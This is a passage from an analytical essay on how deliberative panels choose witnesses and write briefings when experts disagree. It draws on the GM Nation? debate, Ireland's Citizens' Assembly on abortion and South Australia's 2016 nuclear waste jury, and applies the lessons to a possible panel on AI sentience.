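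The organisers had to defend the results against two criticisms. The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented the GM companies, claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the forms. Grant rejected this. The second criticism concerned the closed groups, which the organisers had used as a check on the open meetings. They had concluded from these groups that the wider public did not have different values from an activist minority. In a letter to *Nature*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend doubted that the groups could support this conclusion. In reply, the organisers played down the claim and stressed that the groups had shown how people's views developed over two weeks. This was sensible, because seventy-seven people cannot represent a country, and saying "not yet" to GM crops is very different from saying "never".

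GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* accused the evaluation of attacking an unwelcome result when the government was to blame for the debate's faults. The charge is only partly fair, since the evaluators also reported that the debate had too little time and money, and no clear influence on the policy that followed. A committee of MPs also blamed the funding and the deadline, and called the debate "an opportunity missed", according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism*.

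### Four ways to set out a disputed claim

The workbook used one of at least four possible formats. The differences are easiest to see when each format presents the same claim. At the Birmingham launch, a participant called John asked what would happen to wildlife if GM crops reduced the number of insects in the fields. This was in dispute in 2003. Scientists had altered some crops to survive a weedkiller that kills most other plants, and the farm-scale trials were examining how this way of farming affected wildlife. The wording below is invented, but it uses only what a writer could have known that June.

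| Format | How the claim might read |
|---|---|
| Single neutral text | These crops could affect farmland wildlife, depending on how farmers use weedkiller. Trials are under way. |
| Paired statements | **For:** Farmers can spray later in the season, which leaves weeds for insects and birds to feed on. **Against:** The weedkiller clears fields so thoroughly that insects and birds lose their food. |
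| Attributed positions | A company that sells the seed expects wildlife to benefit, and cites trials it paid for. A wildlife charity expects harm, and cites falling bird numbers on ordinary farms but no trials of these crops. |
| Map of the dispute | **Agreed:** The weedkiller kills most plants except the crop, and many farmland birds eat insects or weed seeds. **Disputed:** Whether farmers would spray late enough to leave more food than they do now. **What would settle it:** Counts of weeds and insects in GM and ordinary fields. Trial results are due in October. **What counting cannot settle:** How much wildlife to give up for cheaper crops. |

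A single neutral text is short and easy to read, and it works well where specialists mostly agree, as they did on the climate science for Climate Assembly UK. On a disputed question, the writer tends to use phrases like "could affect", which are too vague to be either objectionable or useful. The writer's own judgement is also harder to spot, because it lies in the choice of words and comparisons. This remains a concern for people who explain gene editing to the public. NCCPE's *Genome Editing Public Engagement Synergy* (2023), from a British centre for public engagement, includes a guide to using analogies and metaphors among its products.

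Paired statements protect the organiser from the charge of leaving a side out, and each side can check its own column. The usual failure is false balance, but the briefing can also be dull. Evans and Plows note that some critics found the *GM Nation?* information pack too bland. Paired statements also leave little room for a third opinion, such as waiting, which people in the closed groups tended to favour.

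When a briefing names who holds each position, readers can see who stands to gain from a claim. A juror who knows that a company paid for its own trials will ask better questions about them. But readers may judge the speaker and ignore the evidence. The National Consumer Council reported that only 31 per cent of people trusted the government to tell the truth about GM, so many readers might have dismissed a correct statement if it was attributed to a ministry.

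A map of the dispute comes closest to what participants in 2003 asked for, since it begins with the facts that all sides accept. It also separates the question that trials could answer from the question of how much wildlife is worth giving up, which citizens can judge as well as anyone. But it is the slowest format to produce, because people who distrust each other have to agree on which facts they share. A side that benefits from doubt can also get a well-supported fact listed as disputed by refusing to accept it. Organisers of some nuclear deliberations have had opposed specialists write briefings together, which takes more time and money than Grant's board had.

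When experts are divided, the best briefing for a panel is probably one that sets out the competing positions, with names and sources attached to each disputed point. Each side should approve the wording of its own position but have no power over the other's. If one side refuses to accept a fact as agreed, it should have to give its reason in print, and a neutral group should decide whether to list the point as agreed or disputed.

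The same format would suit AI sentience better than two columns headed "sentient" and "not sentient", which would leave out specialists who think nobody has grounds for a verdict. The entry on what would settle the question would be hard to write. In 2003 a writer could give a count of weeds and insects and the month when the results were due. On AI sentience, the writer would often have to list rival tests and explain why some specialists reject each one.

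## Choosing witnesses through a chair and expert advisers: the Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion

Members of a citizens' assembly can question each witness in person, whereas readers of the *GM Nation?* workbook had nobody to question about its "views for" and "views against". This gives whoever picks the witnesses much of the influence that a briefing's writer has. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose first topic was abortion, left the choice largely to a judge. Specialists advised her, and a group that included some of the members had to approve the names. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) describes the assembly as one of the most widely cited examples of deliberative democracy.

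In 1983 Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which became Article 40.3.3. It recognised that the unborn had a right to life equal to the mother's, and committed the state to defending that right as far as practicable. By 2016 doctors could lawfully end a pregnancy only when the woman's life was at real and substantial risk, including from suicide. *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) reports that opinion polls showed strong support for a more liberal law and that the United Nations Human Rights Committee was pressing for one. Fine Gael, which led the new minority government, had promised an assembly in its manifesto. Katherine Zappone, an independent politician whose support it needed, had made the issue a condition of joining the government. In *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* (2017), Eoin Carolan,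 a constitutional lawyer who spoke on the assembly's first weekend, mentions a suspicion that the government wanted to put off a referendum until someone else had to deal with it.

### From the resolution to the invitation

Both houses of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, approved the assembly in July 2016. Their resolution set five topics, required 99 randomly chosen members who would broadly reflect the population, and provided for an expert advisory group. The government appointed Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, as chair. The Citizens' Assembly's *About the 2016–2018 Citizens' Assembly* lists five main roles for the Expert Advisory Group:

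1. Help the chair and the secretariat build a fair, balanced and comprehensive programme.
2. Give background advice on the issues.
3. Advise on the criteria for selecting specialist witnesses.
4. Recommend names, which a Steering Group would then ratify.
5. Help the chair and the secretariat select speakers from civil society and advocacy groups.

The Steering Group consisted of the chair, the secretariat and members whom the assembly elected. The chair issued the invitations on the assembly's behalf.

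Seven people from medicine, law, ethics and political science advised on abortion. They included Oran Doyle and Rachael Walsh, lawyers from Trinity College Dublin, and John Garry of Queen's University Belfast, a specialist in deliberation who advised on all five topics.

Practice differed from the rules in several ways. For example, under the rules the assembly was to set up the advisory group, but Farrell and colleagues report that the secretariat appointed its members. Civil servants therefore picked the people who recommended the witnesses.

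The Steering Group's power to ratify names may have had little effect on which witnesses were chosen. The Citizens' Assembly's *Final Report on Manner in which Referenda are Held Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018) describes the group's work on the last two topics. The group met once before one weekend and twice before the other, for about two hours each time, heard an overview of the speakers and approved them. The description mentions no name that the group rejected. Members with no legal or medical training could have noticed a lopsided list but could hardly have known that a better witness was missing.

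Laffoy's own account suggests that the decision was largely hers. In September 2017 she explained her methods to a parliamentary committee in a statement that the Oireachtas published. She said she had judged each factual speaker on expertise and on "my view" of their ability to give impartial information. She said that the secretariat and the advisers had helped her plan the programme, but did not mention the Steering Group.

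This at least made it clear who was responsible for the choice of speakers, and Laffoy defended her choices to the members and later to politicians. She also put every paper and public session online, which the resolution had not required. But a complaint about a witness went to the person who had chosen that witness, and none of the assembly's 17 rules of procedure set out how to handle such a complaint or correct an error in the evidence.

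### Neutral on the facts, opposed on the ethics

Laffoy applied different rules to speakers on facts and speakers on ethics. Speakers on law and medicine had to be experts who could give impartial information without commenting on whether the Eighth Amendment was good or bad. On ethics, the members first heard an overview of ethical reasoning and then speakers who openly disagreed. According to the Citizens' Assembly (2017) transcript of the last abortion weekend, she told the members that they had begun with facts, and that they had given each side equal time, which she called the usual practice, only when they heard the advocacy groups.

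A summary that the Citizens' Assembly (2017) prepared for its members names all the speakers, and sorting them by subject gives these totals:

| Witnesses | Number | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 8 | Explain the law impartially |
| Doctors and others on health, services and support | 12 | Explain practice and figures impartially |
| Ethicist giving an overview | 1 | Explain ethical reasoning without discussing abortion |
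| Ethicists arguing a side | 4 | Present a pro-life or a pro-choice case |
| Advocacy and representative groups | 17 | Argue their own position |
| Women affected by the amendment | 6 | Tell their own story |

Accounts of the assembly usually give a figure of 25 witnesses, which counts only the professionals in the first four rows. Including the groups brings the total to 42, and including the women as well brings it to 48. The parliamentary committee that later examined the recommendations heard 34 experts in a separate process.

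Mark Sheehan, an ethicist from Oxford, gave the overview in November 2016, on how people make decisions and give reasons for them. In January, Helen Watt and Bobbie Farsides argued opposite sides on the moral status of the foetus. The programme used both sides' terms, calling the subject the moral status of "the Unborn/Foetus". A second pairing, on reproductive autonomy, was delayed until February because a speaker withdrew for personal reasons. Dónal Ó Mathúna then argued that talk of autonomy was unfair to the unborn, who had no power at all, and Joan McCarthy replied that the amendment demanded unreasonable self-sacrifice from pregnant women.

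Keeping the overview away from abortion was a good idea because members could practise judging an argument before they had to judge one on which they might already have strong feelings. Pairing the ethicists also made clear to members that no expert could settle the moral question for them. Climate Assembly UK later made a similar distinction by labelling its speakers as informants or advocates.

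Laffoy's defence of the factual rule is less convincing. She told the Oireachtas committee that, because the witnesses were neutral, members "were not burdened" with wondering whether personal views lay behind the information. But Evans and Plows think ordinary people are good at spotting vested interests. A member who believes somebody has already checked every factual witness for bias has less reason to ask who employs them.

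### What the members could change

At the end of the first weekend the members discussed what else they needed to know, and the organisers built much of the programme around their answers. The members heard about foetal abnormalities in January. In February they heard about abortion in other countries, particularly Britain, and about rape. In March three lawyers dealt with questions left over from earlier discussions. Laffoy had hoped to finish in four weekends, but in January she decided that the law was complicated enough to need a fifth, in April, for the recommendations alone.

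The Irish members could ask for a subject but did not choose the specialist who would speak on it, whereas a jury in South Australia chose some of its own witnesses. The Irish members came closest to choosing speakers in February, when the organisers asked them which advocacy groups they wanted to hear. Laffoy made the final decision, considering the members' preferences, how far each group's written submission dealt with the Eighth Amendment, whether it contained anything new, and the need for balance on the day and across the whole programme. Judging by their known positions, eight of the 17 groups opposed abortion and eight wanted a more liberal law; the other was the Church of Ireland's General Synod. Each group could send a five-page paper, spoke for ten minutes and then answered questions. Campaign groups had no other way to take part in the meetings, because the recruiters did not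 accept anyone who had acted as an advocate on the subject as a member.

The six women spoke because the members had asked to hear from people directly affected by the amendment. The organisers looked first among women who had written to the assembly, and for one kind of situation they asked a representative group to help find someone. Katherine Side, who teaches gender studies in Newfoundland, writes in *Changed Utterly the Citizens Assembly on the 8th Amendment* (2022) that advocacy groups identified the contributors, but Laffoy's account is more specific and probably more reliable. The organisers recorded the women anonymously, edited the recordings and showed the women the result before playing it to the members. The accounts averaged eight and a half minutes. Three of the six women had had abortions. Side considers the inclusion of the other three a missed opportunity to show more of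 what women went through to get an abortion, but the amendment also affected women who continued their pregnancies.

Members of the public and organisations also sent in 13,075 submissions, by Side's count. The Citizens' Assembly's *Submissions on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* has only about 12,200 of them, partly because some people asked to have theirs removed. The members discussed a random sample of 300. Two legal scholars, Fiona de Londras and Mima Markicevic, analysed more than 1,000 submissions and concluded that they had made remarkably little difference to the proceedings. This is unsurprising, since the members could not have read them all between weekend meetings. The submissions mattered mainly as a pool from which Laffoy drew the groups and most of the women.

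The members also changed the list of options, the part of Climate Assembly UK that Birch criticised. Laffoy and the secretariat drafted the ballot papers in weekly consultation with the advisers. She guessed that they had spent about 15 hours on it. The Steering Group met twice to comment. The draft that the members discussed in April listed eight possible grounds for abortion, and the version they voted on listed thirteen. The wording on what parliament should be able to legislate about also gained a reference to the rights of the pregnant woman.

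The members voted 79 to 12 against keeping Article 40.3.3 in full. They then voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 51 to 38 for a new clause giving parliament explicit power to legislate on abortion. Sixty-four per cent thought abortion should be lawful for any reason, though they differed on how late in pregnancy it should be allowed. According to Carolan, these results were more liberal than most politicians seem to have expected.

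### Complaints from both sides

The most serious complaint concerned two speakers in February. Patricia Lohr, who described how British women obtain abortions, was medical director of the British Pregnancy Advisory Service (BPAS), a charity that provides them. Gilda Sedgh, who outlined global abortion trends, worked at the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation in New York. The Pro Life Campaign accused both organisations of having deep roots in the abortion industry. It also said the assembly had completely ignored the amendment's benefits to Irish society.

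Laffoy replied at the end of the weekend, without naming the campaign. According to RTÉ's *Chair of Citizens' Assembly defends selection of speakers*, she said she had looked for highly experienced people who had taken no position on the Eighth Amendment. When a speaker had links to an organisation that people associated with one side, she had asked for a factual account of the existing situation.

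The reply probably deals well enough with what the speakers said, since the head of a British clinic's medical staff knows how British clinics work, but it doesn't address what the members knew about the speakers. One of the 17 advocacy groups, Family & Life, used its paper for the March weekend to complain that BPAS had come "under the guise of independent experts". It wrote that nobody had told the members that BPAS was Britain's largest abortion business and aimed to increase its share of the country's abortions. The assembly deserves some credit for letting a critic put this objection to the members before they voted, whereas DFID complained about the Prajateerpu report long after the jury had gone home. But reading out a sentence about BPAS's work and income before Lohr spoke would have been fairer to everyone, including Lohr.

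The Abortion Rights Campaign's *Analysis of Saturday 7 January session of the Citizens' Assembly* also objected to the prominence of Watt, who had argued that an embryo has full human status from conception. The campaign pointed out that very few Irish people thought abortion should never be allowed, and argued that pairing her with Farsides therefore gave the members a poor picture of the moral questions people were asking. Paired statements in the *GM Nation?* workbook caused the same problem of false balance. Two speakers can represent a debate about whether a foetus has rights, but most of the public held views in between, which nobody on the January panel was assigned to defend.

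The advisers' impartiality was harder to assess. The assembly's 2018 report says that it chose advisers on the last two topics for their expertise, impartiality and availability, but not how anyone established that they were impartial. Advisers made no public comment while the assembly was working on their topic. Peter Thorne, a climate scientist who advised on a later topic, joked on his research centre's blog, ICARUS Maynooth (2018), that he was now "allowed, apparently, to discuss this". Silence stops advisers from campaigning during the process, but it will not reassure people who suspect that an adviser made up their mind years earlier. They would learn more from a published list of what each adviser had previously written, signed or earned on the subject.

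Side complains that none of the advisers specialised in access to abortion. She argues that the organisers treated people who had never campaigned as impartial, and excluded constitutional lawyers who had also worked for reproductive rights. Doctors have a professional interest in who controls abortion, but only the two women from BPAS and Guttmacher faced questions about divided loyalties. Her argument has some merit, because a doctor who has kept quiet about a law may simply be comfortable with it. But a chair who had put campaigning lawyers on the factual panel would have needed one from each side, and the members would have lost the plain account of the law that they needed first.

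Some of the worst statements came from people whose bias was obvious. According to Side, advocates told members that hormones make pregnant women incapable of rational decisions, and that British law does not protect babies' lives. A doctor could have quickly corrected the first claim, and a lawyer the second. The advisers could answer members' questions if the chair thought it appropriate, but under the rules nobody was responsible for correcting speakers.

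The organisers were stricter about membership than about evidence, which never got a comparable check. In early 2018 a random check by the secretariat showed that a recruiter had found seven new members through friends and family instead of by knocking on doors. Laffoy ordered an audit, published it and announced that the assembly's majority view on four questions about referendums could no longer be determined.

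### What the surveys and the referendum can show

The political scientists David Farrell and Jane Suiter surveyed the members after each meeting, and the secretariat received a report each time. In the results Farrell and colleagues published from the five abortion weekends, most members said they felt free to raise their views, had plenty of chances to speak and thought others respected what they said. They were a little less sure that nobody had dominated the discussion. Thirteen members interviewed near the end of the assembly generally agreed that abortion had been the tensest topic. In April some members had alleged lobbying and undue influence, and Laffoy asked them to regain their collegiality.

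These results cover the conversation at the tables but not whether members thought the witnesses were fair, which the organisers of Climate Assembly UK did ask. The Irish Research Council and the assembly's own secretariat jointly funded the research, though it is hard to see how that would have affected such ordinary questions.

The result of the May 2018 referendum, which admirers of the assembly more often cite, is poor evidence that the assembly was well run. In that referendum, 66.4 per cent of voters approved a new clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion, but they might have done the same if the assembly had heard only one side or had never met.

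Doyle and Walsh (2020), two of the assembly's advisers, traced in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* what happened to the 28 constitutional changes that this assembly and an earlier Irish convention had recommended. Only three led to amendments, on abortion, same-sex marriage and the removal of blasphemy as an offence. In all three cases there was already public pressure for change, and the change did not conflict with what the government wanted. Lowering the minimum age for presidents also went to a referendum, and 73 per cent of voters rejected it.

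Doyle and Walsh do think that the assembly helped to shape the new clause and put abortion on request on the political agenda. Large majorities had opposed abortion on request when the assembly began. In *Constitutional amendment and public will formation* (2022), they argue that the assembly played a significant part in building support for allowing it in the first twelve weeks, but they worry that its members were not representative enough to justify that influence. As former advisers, they had a reason to credit the process, so their doubts are more credible than their praise. Neither article could show that the witnesses were well chosen, because an assembly can influence a country just as easily with bad evidence.

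### How much of the dispute was about facts?

The medical witnesses explained how doctors diagnose foetal abnormalities, what care a woman receives afterwards and how the 2013 law on risks to a woman's life worked in hospitals. Little of this was in serious dispute among doctors. The deepest disagreement was moral, and the members heard both sides of it. We can therefore learn more from the assembly about handling divided values than about handling contested science.

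The choice of subjects can be biased even when every witness is accurate and neutral. When the Pro Life Campaign complained that the assembly had ignored the amendment's benefits, it was objecting to which facts were presented, not to their accuracy. Sessions on rape and fatal foetal abnormality drew attention to the cases in which the law seemed harshest. A session on children born because their mothers could not easily get an abortion would have drawn attention to different cases, and an impartial statistician could have led either one. Laffoy could fairly answer that the members had asked for the subjects they got, but they did so after a first weekend that the organisers had planned, and people seldom ask about subjects that nobody has mentioned.

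The rule was harder to apply to legal questions. Lawyers disagreed about what would happen if voters deleted Article 40.3.3 without replacing it. Carolan explains that nobody was sure whether the constitution had protected the unborn before 1983, since several judges had said that it did. It was also unclear whether deletion would restore the earlier position. One barrister, Brian Murray, gave the presentation on the consequences of keeping, repealing or amending the article. He may well have set out the competing views fairly, but the members had no second lawyer on that question to tell them if he had not.

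This issue was behind the 50 to 39 vote on whether to replace the article or delete it, and the result caused some confusion inside and outside the assembly. The parliamentary committee later preferred deletion, but the Attorney General then advised the government to take an approach closer to the assembly's. Because well-qualified lawyers disagreed on the question, the members needed to hear from two of them.

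The assembly's 2018 report contains a better rule for such cases. On the last two topics, the advisers had to ensure that members heard both sides wherever experts could make credible, directly conflicting arguments. The rule applies to any subject on which experts disagree, whereas Laffoy's exception applied only to ethics. Someone still has to decide which arguments are credible, and there may be more than two sides.

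The same assembly needed no such exception for climate change. Parliament took it for granted that the problem was real and asked how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling it. The members spent four days on climate change, compared with nine and a half on abortion, and Farrell and colleagues thought it clearly deserved more. Because there was a scientific consensus, the advisers could look for people who explained it well. A chair choosing witnesses on AI sentience would have no such consensus, and would need opposing specialists on the facts as well as on the ethics.

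## Letting panel members choose the witnesses: South Australia's nuclear waste jury

In South Australia in 2016, members of a citizens' jury on nuclear waste voted for witnesses by name. Members of the Irish assembly could ask for a subject, but a judge decided who would speak on it. Letting jurors choose is attractive when specialists are divided, because it makes it harder to accuse the organisers of packing the witness list. Some South Australian jurors still made that accusation, and supporters of the waste proposal complained that the jurors themselves had packed the list.

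### From a Royal Commission to two juries

In 2015 the state government set up a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, on whether South Australia should do more in uranium mining, enrichment, nuclear power and waste storage. It heard 132 expert witnesses over 37 sitting days, according to Stephen Mullighan MP's *Your say on our nuclear involvement*. In May 2016 it recommended that the state pursue a business storing and disposing of used nuclear fuel, as World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* reports. Other countries would send their fuel and pay for the service, and the Commission's modelling forecast a very large income.

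Premier Jay Weatherill was enthusiastic about mini-publics. His government asked the newDemocracy Foundation, a non-profit research group, to design a consultation, and the firm democracyCo ran the juries. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) explains that newDemocracy chose the design because hardly anyone reads a Royal Commission report and people do not trust government agencies to report public feedback fairly. Carson was newDemocracy's research director, so her criticisms of the project carry more weight than her praise.

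The first jury only had to read the Commission's report and pick out what the whole state needed to discuss. According to Participedia's *Get to Know Nuclear* (2016), newDemocracy posted 25,000 invitations, received 1,121 replies and drew 54 people from them, including four reserves. Carson puts the jury at 52. The jury met for four days in June and July.

The newDemocracy Foundation's plan for this jury, *Process Design for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Project* (2016), stated that "Control over sources is central to trust". It argued that the public would have more faith in the jurors' summary if the jurors had heard experts they chose themselves. It added that no source is perfectly impartial and that a jury's own diversity is the best counterweight to bias. But the plan gave jurors this control only after a common grounding. They were to spend their first weekend in long sessions with the Commission's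 own people, and then with a wide range of people who had made submissions to it. After that, they could ask anyone for information.

On the first day, the jurors questioned members of the Commission and discussed which experts they wanted. On the second, they heard eight presentations, which covered Aboriginal views, science, business, tourism and farming. They chose safety, consent, trust and economics as the themes for the state to discuss. Carson reports that both the jurors and the government were very satisfied.

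The government then held about 100 public events. A second jury of 328 people, including some from the first, met over three weekends ending in early November. It considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could take other countries' nuclear waste. Newspapers usually gave the jury's size as 350.

### Two hundred names and five stickers

The fullest account of how the second jury got its witnesses comes from Haydon Manning, a political scientist at Flinders University. He spoke to the jury as a witness and wanted the government to keep studying the proposal. Manning (2016), in *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury*, relied on jurors and organisers for what happened on the days he was not there. By his account and InDaily's, the selection had five steps:

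1. A stakeholder reference group of 12 organisations drew up a list of about 160 possible witnesses.
2. At the end of the first day, each juror took home a booklet with a short biography of every person on the list.
3. Late on the second day, the jurors could add names. About 40 more went up on a wall, without biographies.
4. Each juror received five red stickers to place against the names they wanted. Some put all five on one name.
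5. After the vote, democracyCo invited further witnesses.

The jurors therefore chose mostly from a list that other people had written. Manning counted five opponents of the proposal in the reference group, including Friends of the Earth and the state's Conservation Council, and only a couple of supporters, Business SA and the mining industry's representative body. Carson and Schecter (2017), in *Choosing Expert Speakers*, write that government employees and an oversight committee also had considerable input. They call the session where jurors set their priorities "somewhat-chaotic".

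A juror who gave each biography one minute would have needed two hours and 40 minutes that evening. On the second day, the jurors had to decide who could best help them judge the proposal, and they knew less about it than the designers had intended. According to Carson, speakers on the first day had mainly explained how the Commission had worked, because activists had attacked its integrity. They had said too little about the facility the state would build, a concrete bunker the size of a stadium, several hundred metres underground.

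### An economics panel with only critics

The vote selected no economist who could explain the Commission's financial model. The jurors picked Richard Blandy, Richard Denniss, Barbara Pocock and Mark Diesendorf for the economics panel, and all four opposed the proposal. Ben Heard, a doctoral student who researched the economics of nuclear fuel and supported the proposal, complained in *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list* (2016) that none of them specialised in that field.

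Heard's article, published after the verdict, contains two replies that the jurors missed. Denniss had compared the future market for used fuel to the volatile oil market. Heard replied that the comparison fails because power stations can easily stockpile nuclear fuel, while countries hold only a month or two of oil. Blandy had asked why other countries would not enter the business if it was so profitable. Heard answered that few countries would be trusted with the material and that the first to build a site would be very hard to undercut. He may be wrong on both points, but the jury should have had the chance to consider them.

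Heard's standard for choosing experts might have produced a panel just as one-sided in the other direction. Few people specialise in the economics of storing other countries' nuclear waste, and many of those who understood this model had helped to write or review it. General economists can reasonably ask whether the customers in a forecast have agreed to pay. Even Heard thought the government still had to find out what price interested countries would offer, how much waste they had and whether they would pay in advance.

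To fill the gap, democracyCo put Tim Johnson on the economics panel. He worked for Jacobs, the consultancy that had done the modelling. democracyCo also arranged an extra session for all the jurors, at which Mike Young, an economist who had chaired the Commission's advisory committee on the modelling, spoke alongside Denniss. Heard describes Johnson as the lead author of the modelling. Manning says that Johnson was its project manager, was not an economist and had done no economic work for the Commission. Heard and Manning were on the same side but disagreed about what Johnson was qualified to explain, so the jurors could hardly have known.

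Johnson's evidence did inform the jury, though perhaps not as supporters had hoped. Equality by Lot's *The solution to the ills of citizen juries is more citizen juries* (2016) quotes a passage of the final report in which the majority cited his comment that the modelling had left out the cost of accidents.

### Filling a gap or evening up the sides

InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) reported several jurors' criticism of the added witnesses a few days before the verdict. Brett Aylen, an architect, felt "a little bit manipulated" and thought the jury's choices had surprised the facilitators. Joanne Waters said democracyCo had asked to even up the numbers for and against. Diana Mieglich did not mind the additions, but she thought the process might slightly favour the proposal and noticed that nobody had covered constitutional law.

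Emma Lawson, one of democracyCo's two chief executives, gave a different reason. She compared the questions the jurors had written down before voting with the vote itself, and found that they wanted to understand the financial modelling, regulation and the effects of radiation on health, but had not chosen anyone to explain them. She said she had added three witnesses to fill those gaps and that this was standard practice.

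Both accounts could be true. Lawson was checking which subjects the list covered, while Waters was describing a check of which positions it covered. On economics, both checks led to the same person, because someone who can explain a model has usually worked on it and tends to believe in it. So when an organiser says she is only filling a gap in subject matter, opponents will think she is helping the other side.

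The more serious fault was that the jurors did not know about the rule in advance. Aylen said he would have found the additions more acceptable if democracyCo had said beforehand that it might make them. Another juror, whose article is summarised in Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury*, thought the additions broke a protocol the organisers had published. A third wrote in an online comment that the harder the organisers pushed, the more suspicious the jury became.

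The groups that had helped to write the list disagreed too. Craig Wilkins of the Conservation Council blamed the size of the jury. He told InDaily that the organisers had taken a method meant for fewer than 50 people and made it seven times larger without allowing enough time or money. Nigel McBride of Business SA thought that anti-nuclear views were overrepresented and that anti-nuclear groups had joined the reference group reluctantly. He also thought that democracyCo had acted fairly and that the organisers were entitled to add evidence if a major part was missing.

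The vote may have tilted the witness list one way and the organisers may have tilted it partly back, in which case both sides had grounds for complaint. Complaints from both sides are therefore not proof that organisers got the balance right, though organisers sometimes treat them that way.

### Twelve minutes against a hundred

Manning wrote that Young had 12 minutes to present the Commission's concept and the model behind it, while economists opposed to the proposal had more than 100 minutes over the day. By Manning's count, Young spent only three of the 12 minutes explaining the economic concept itself. Denniss spoke after Young, who had no right of reply. Young told Manning it was "the most biased process I have ever seen".

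The comparison makes the imbalance look somewhat larger than it was. It sets one supporter's time against that of a group of opponents and leaves out Johnson, who defended the modelling on the economics panel. Giving Johnson as much time as Young would still leave a ratio of about four to one. The comparison also covers only one day, and the jury had heard from Weatherill and the Royal Commissioner, Kevin Scarce, on its first day. Manning had a stake in the result, but he had watched and transcribed the economics panel, and the recordings were online, so anyone could check his count.

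Not giving Young a chance to reply to Denniss was a separate fault, and an easy one to avoid. Five minutes would have been enough for the jurors to hear whether he had an answer.

### What five stickers can do

The sticker vote had weaknesses that would have mattered even if every juror had been open-minded. The 328 jurors had five stickers each, which made 1,640 votes for 200 names, or about eight per name. Well-known people would have attracted more, so a winning score was probably well above eight, but most names must have had very few.

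A bloc of 30 jurors who agreed on what they wanted would hold 150 stickers. If the rules allowed stacking, they could put all 150 on one name, about 18 times the average per name, or 50 on each of three names. Manning heard that there appeared to have been some gaming of the vote in favour of critics, though he did not have the totals to show it. Carson estimates that about 5 per cent of the jurors arrived with strong views, roughly the same proportion as in the population. That would be about 16 people with 80 stickers, and there is no reason to assume they all took the same side.

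The obvious remedy, allowing each member only one sticker per name, works well against small groups. Six friends who could otherwise put 30 stickers on one name could put only six on it, which is below the average. The rule does much less against the bloc of 30, who can still give 30 votes to each of five names.

It also doesn't stop a majority from choosing the whole panel. Suppose that 216 jurors lean against a proposal and 112 lean towards it, roughly the split in this jury's final vote, and that they are filling five places. Each side has five favourites, and everybody votes honestly with one sticker per name. The opponents' favourites get 216 votes each and the supporters' get 112 each, so all five places go to opponents and the panel is as one-sided as the one Heard complained about.

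Stacking could have protected the minority. The 112 supporters hold 560 stickers and can put 280 on each of two names. To keep either name off the panel, the opponents would need to put more than 280 stickers on each of four other names. That takes at least 1,124 stickers, and they have only 1,080. The supporters can therefore guarantee themselves two of the five places, but only by organising as a camp, which a jury is supposed to avoid.

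A better approach is to decide what kinds of witness the jury needs before anyone votes on names.

| Rule | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five stickers, stacking allowed | A majority taking every place, if the minority organises | A few people can push one name far up the list |
| One sticker per name | A handful of enthusiasts deciding a place | A majority can fill the whole panel |
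| Places reserved by subject | Nobody to explain regulation or radiation | Every speaker on a subject may take the same side |
| Places reserved by subject and position | A panel with only critics or only supporters | Somebody must decide which positions count and who holds them |

Under the last of these rules, the economics panel might have had two places for people who thought the model sound, two for critics and one for someone who thought the evidence too thin to judge it. The jurors would still have chosen who filled each place. Paper ballots would also help, because jurors who vote by putting stickers on a wall can see which witnesses are popular and vote the same way.

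Carson and Schecter come close to this proposal when they ask how a jury could settle the categories of speaker first, and how it could make sure that every chosen speaker has someone with a contrary view, but they leave both questions unanswered. In the meantime they rely on training jurors to notice confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer experts who already agree with us. Training may help, but an organiser cannot tell in advance whether it has worked, while they can check whether a reserved place has been filled. *Citizens' Jury*, the advice on running juries from South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet, calls for specific criteria for the witness list so that jurors hear a variety of perspectives.

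For a panel on AI sentience, the reserved witness places would have to include one for specialists who think nobody can tell whether an AI is sentient. Members would probably also vote for people they had seen on television. Carson and Schecter sensibly suggest asking a celebrity who cannot come to name someone who shares their position.

There is still a case for giving members some say in the choice of witnesses. Carson and Schecter describe two earlier Australian cases in which a committee of specialists chose the witnesses and left gaps. At the 1999 consensus conference on GM food, the citizens asked for an ethicist, which the committee had not thought of. In 2000 the drinks and packaging industry withdrew its speakers at the last moment from a jury on refundable deposits for bottles and cans. The organisers told the speakers on the other side to stay away and gave the jurors a library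 of written information instead. This treated the two sides equally, but the jurors could not question anyone from either side, and one side could prevent the other from speaking by withdrawing.

### Too many overseers, and none with the last word

When jurors objected to the added witnesses, it was unclear who could rule on the objection. Several bodies shared responsibility for the process, including newDemocracy, democracyCo, the Premier's office, the government agency running the consultation, the reference group and an Advisory Board set up to oversee it all. Governments that hire newDemocracy normally give it the final say over how the process runs. Carson writes that in this case newDemocracy had no practical "final call" because there were too many layers, "all wanting to act responsibly".

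The Advisory Board's members knew about criminal juries, medical research and market research, but not about mini-publics. They first met newDemocracy on the morning of the first jury, after the planning with the Premier's office was over. This poor start does not fully explain the trouble over witnesses some three months later, because there was time in between to write down who could add a witness, who could object and who would decide.

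Unlike the panel at Prajateerpu, the Board published a judgement of its own. Less than two weeks after the verdict, it reported that the scale of the second jury had "proved problematic" and that there were issues with how witnesses were selected and managed, according to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016). It also hinted that a jury may have been the wrong forum for such an emotive question.

A false rumour during the jury showed why somebody needed clear authority to correct errors. Some participants claimed that newDemocracy's founder, Luca Belgiorno-Nettis, had energy investments that gave him a reason to want a yes. Carson says that the Belgiorno-Nettis family's company had invested in solar power and sold out in 2014, so any leftover interest would have favoured a no. newDemocracy decided not to correct the story, for fear of seeming to interfere, and was still unsure in 2017 whether that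 was right. Because an organiser is badly placed to clear its own name, a neutral overseer with the power to make corrections could have checked the claim and read out a short correction instead.

### The verdict, and how much the witness vote explains

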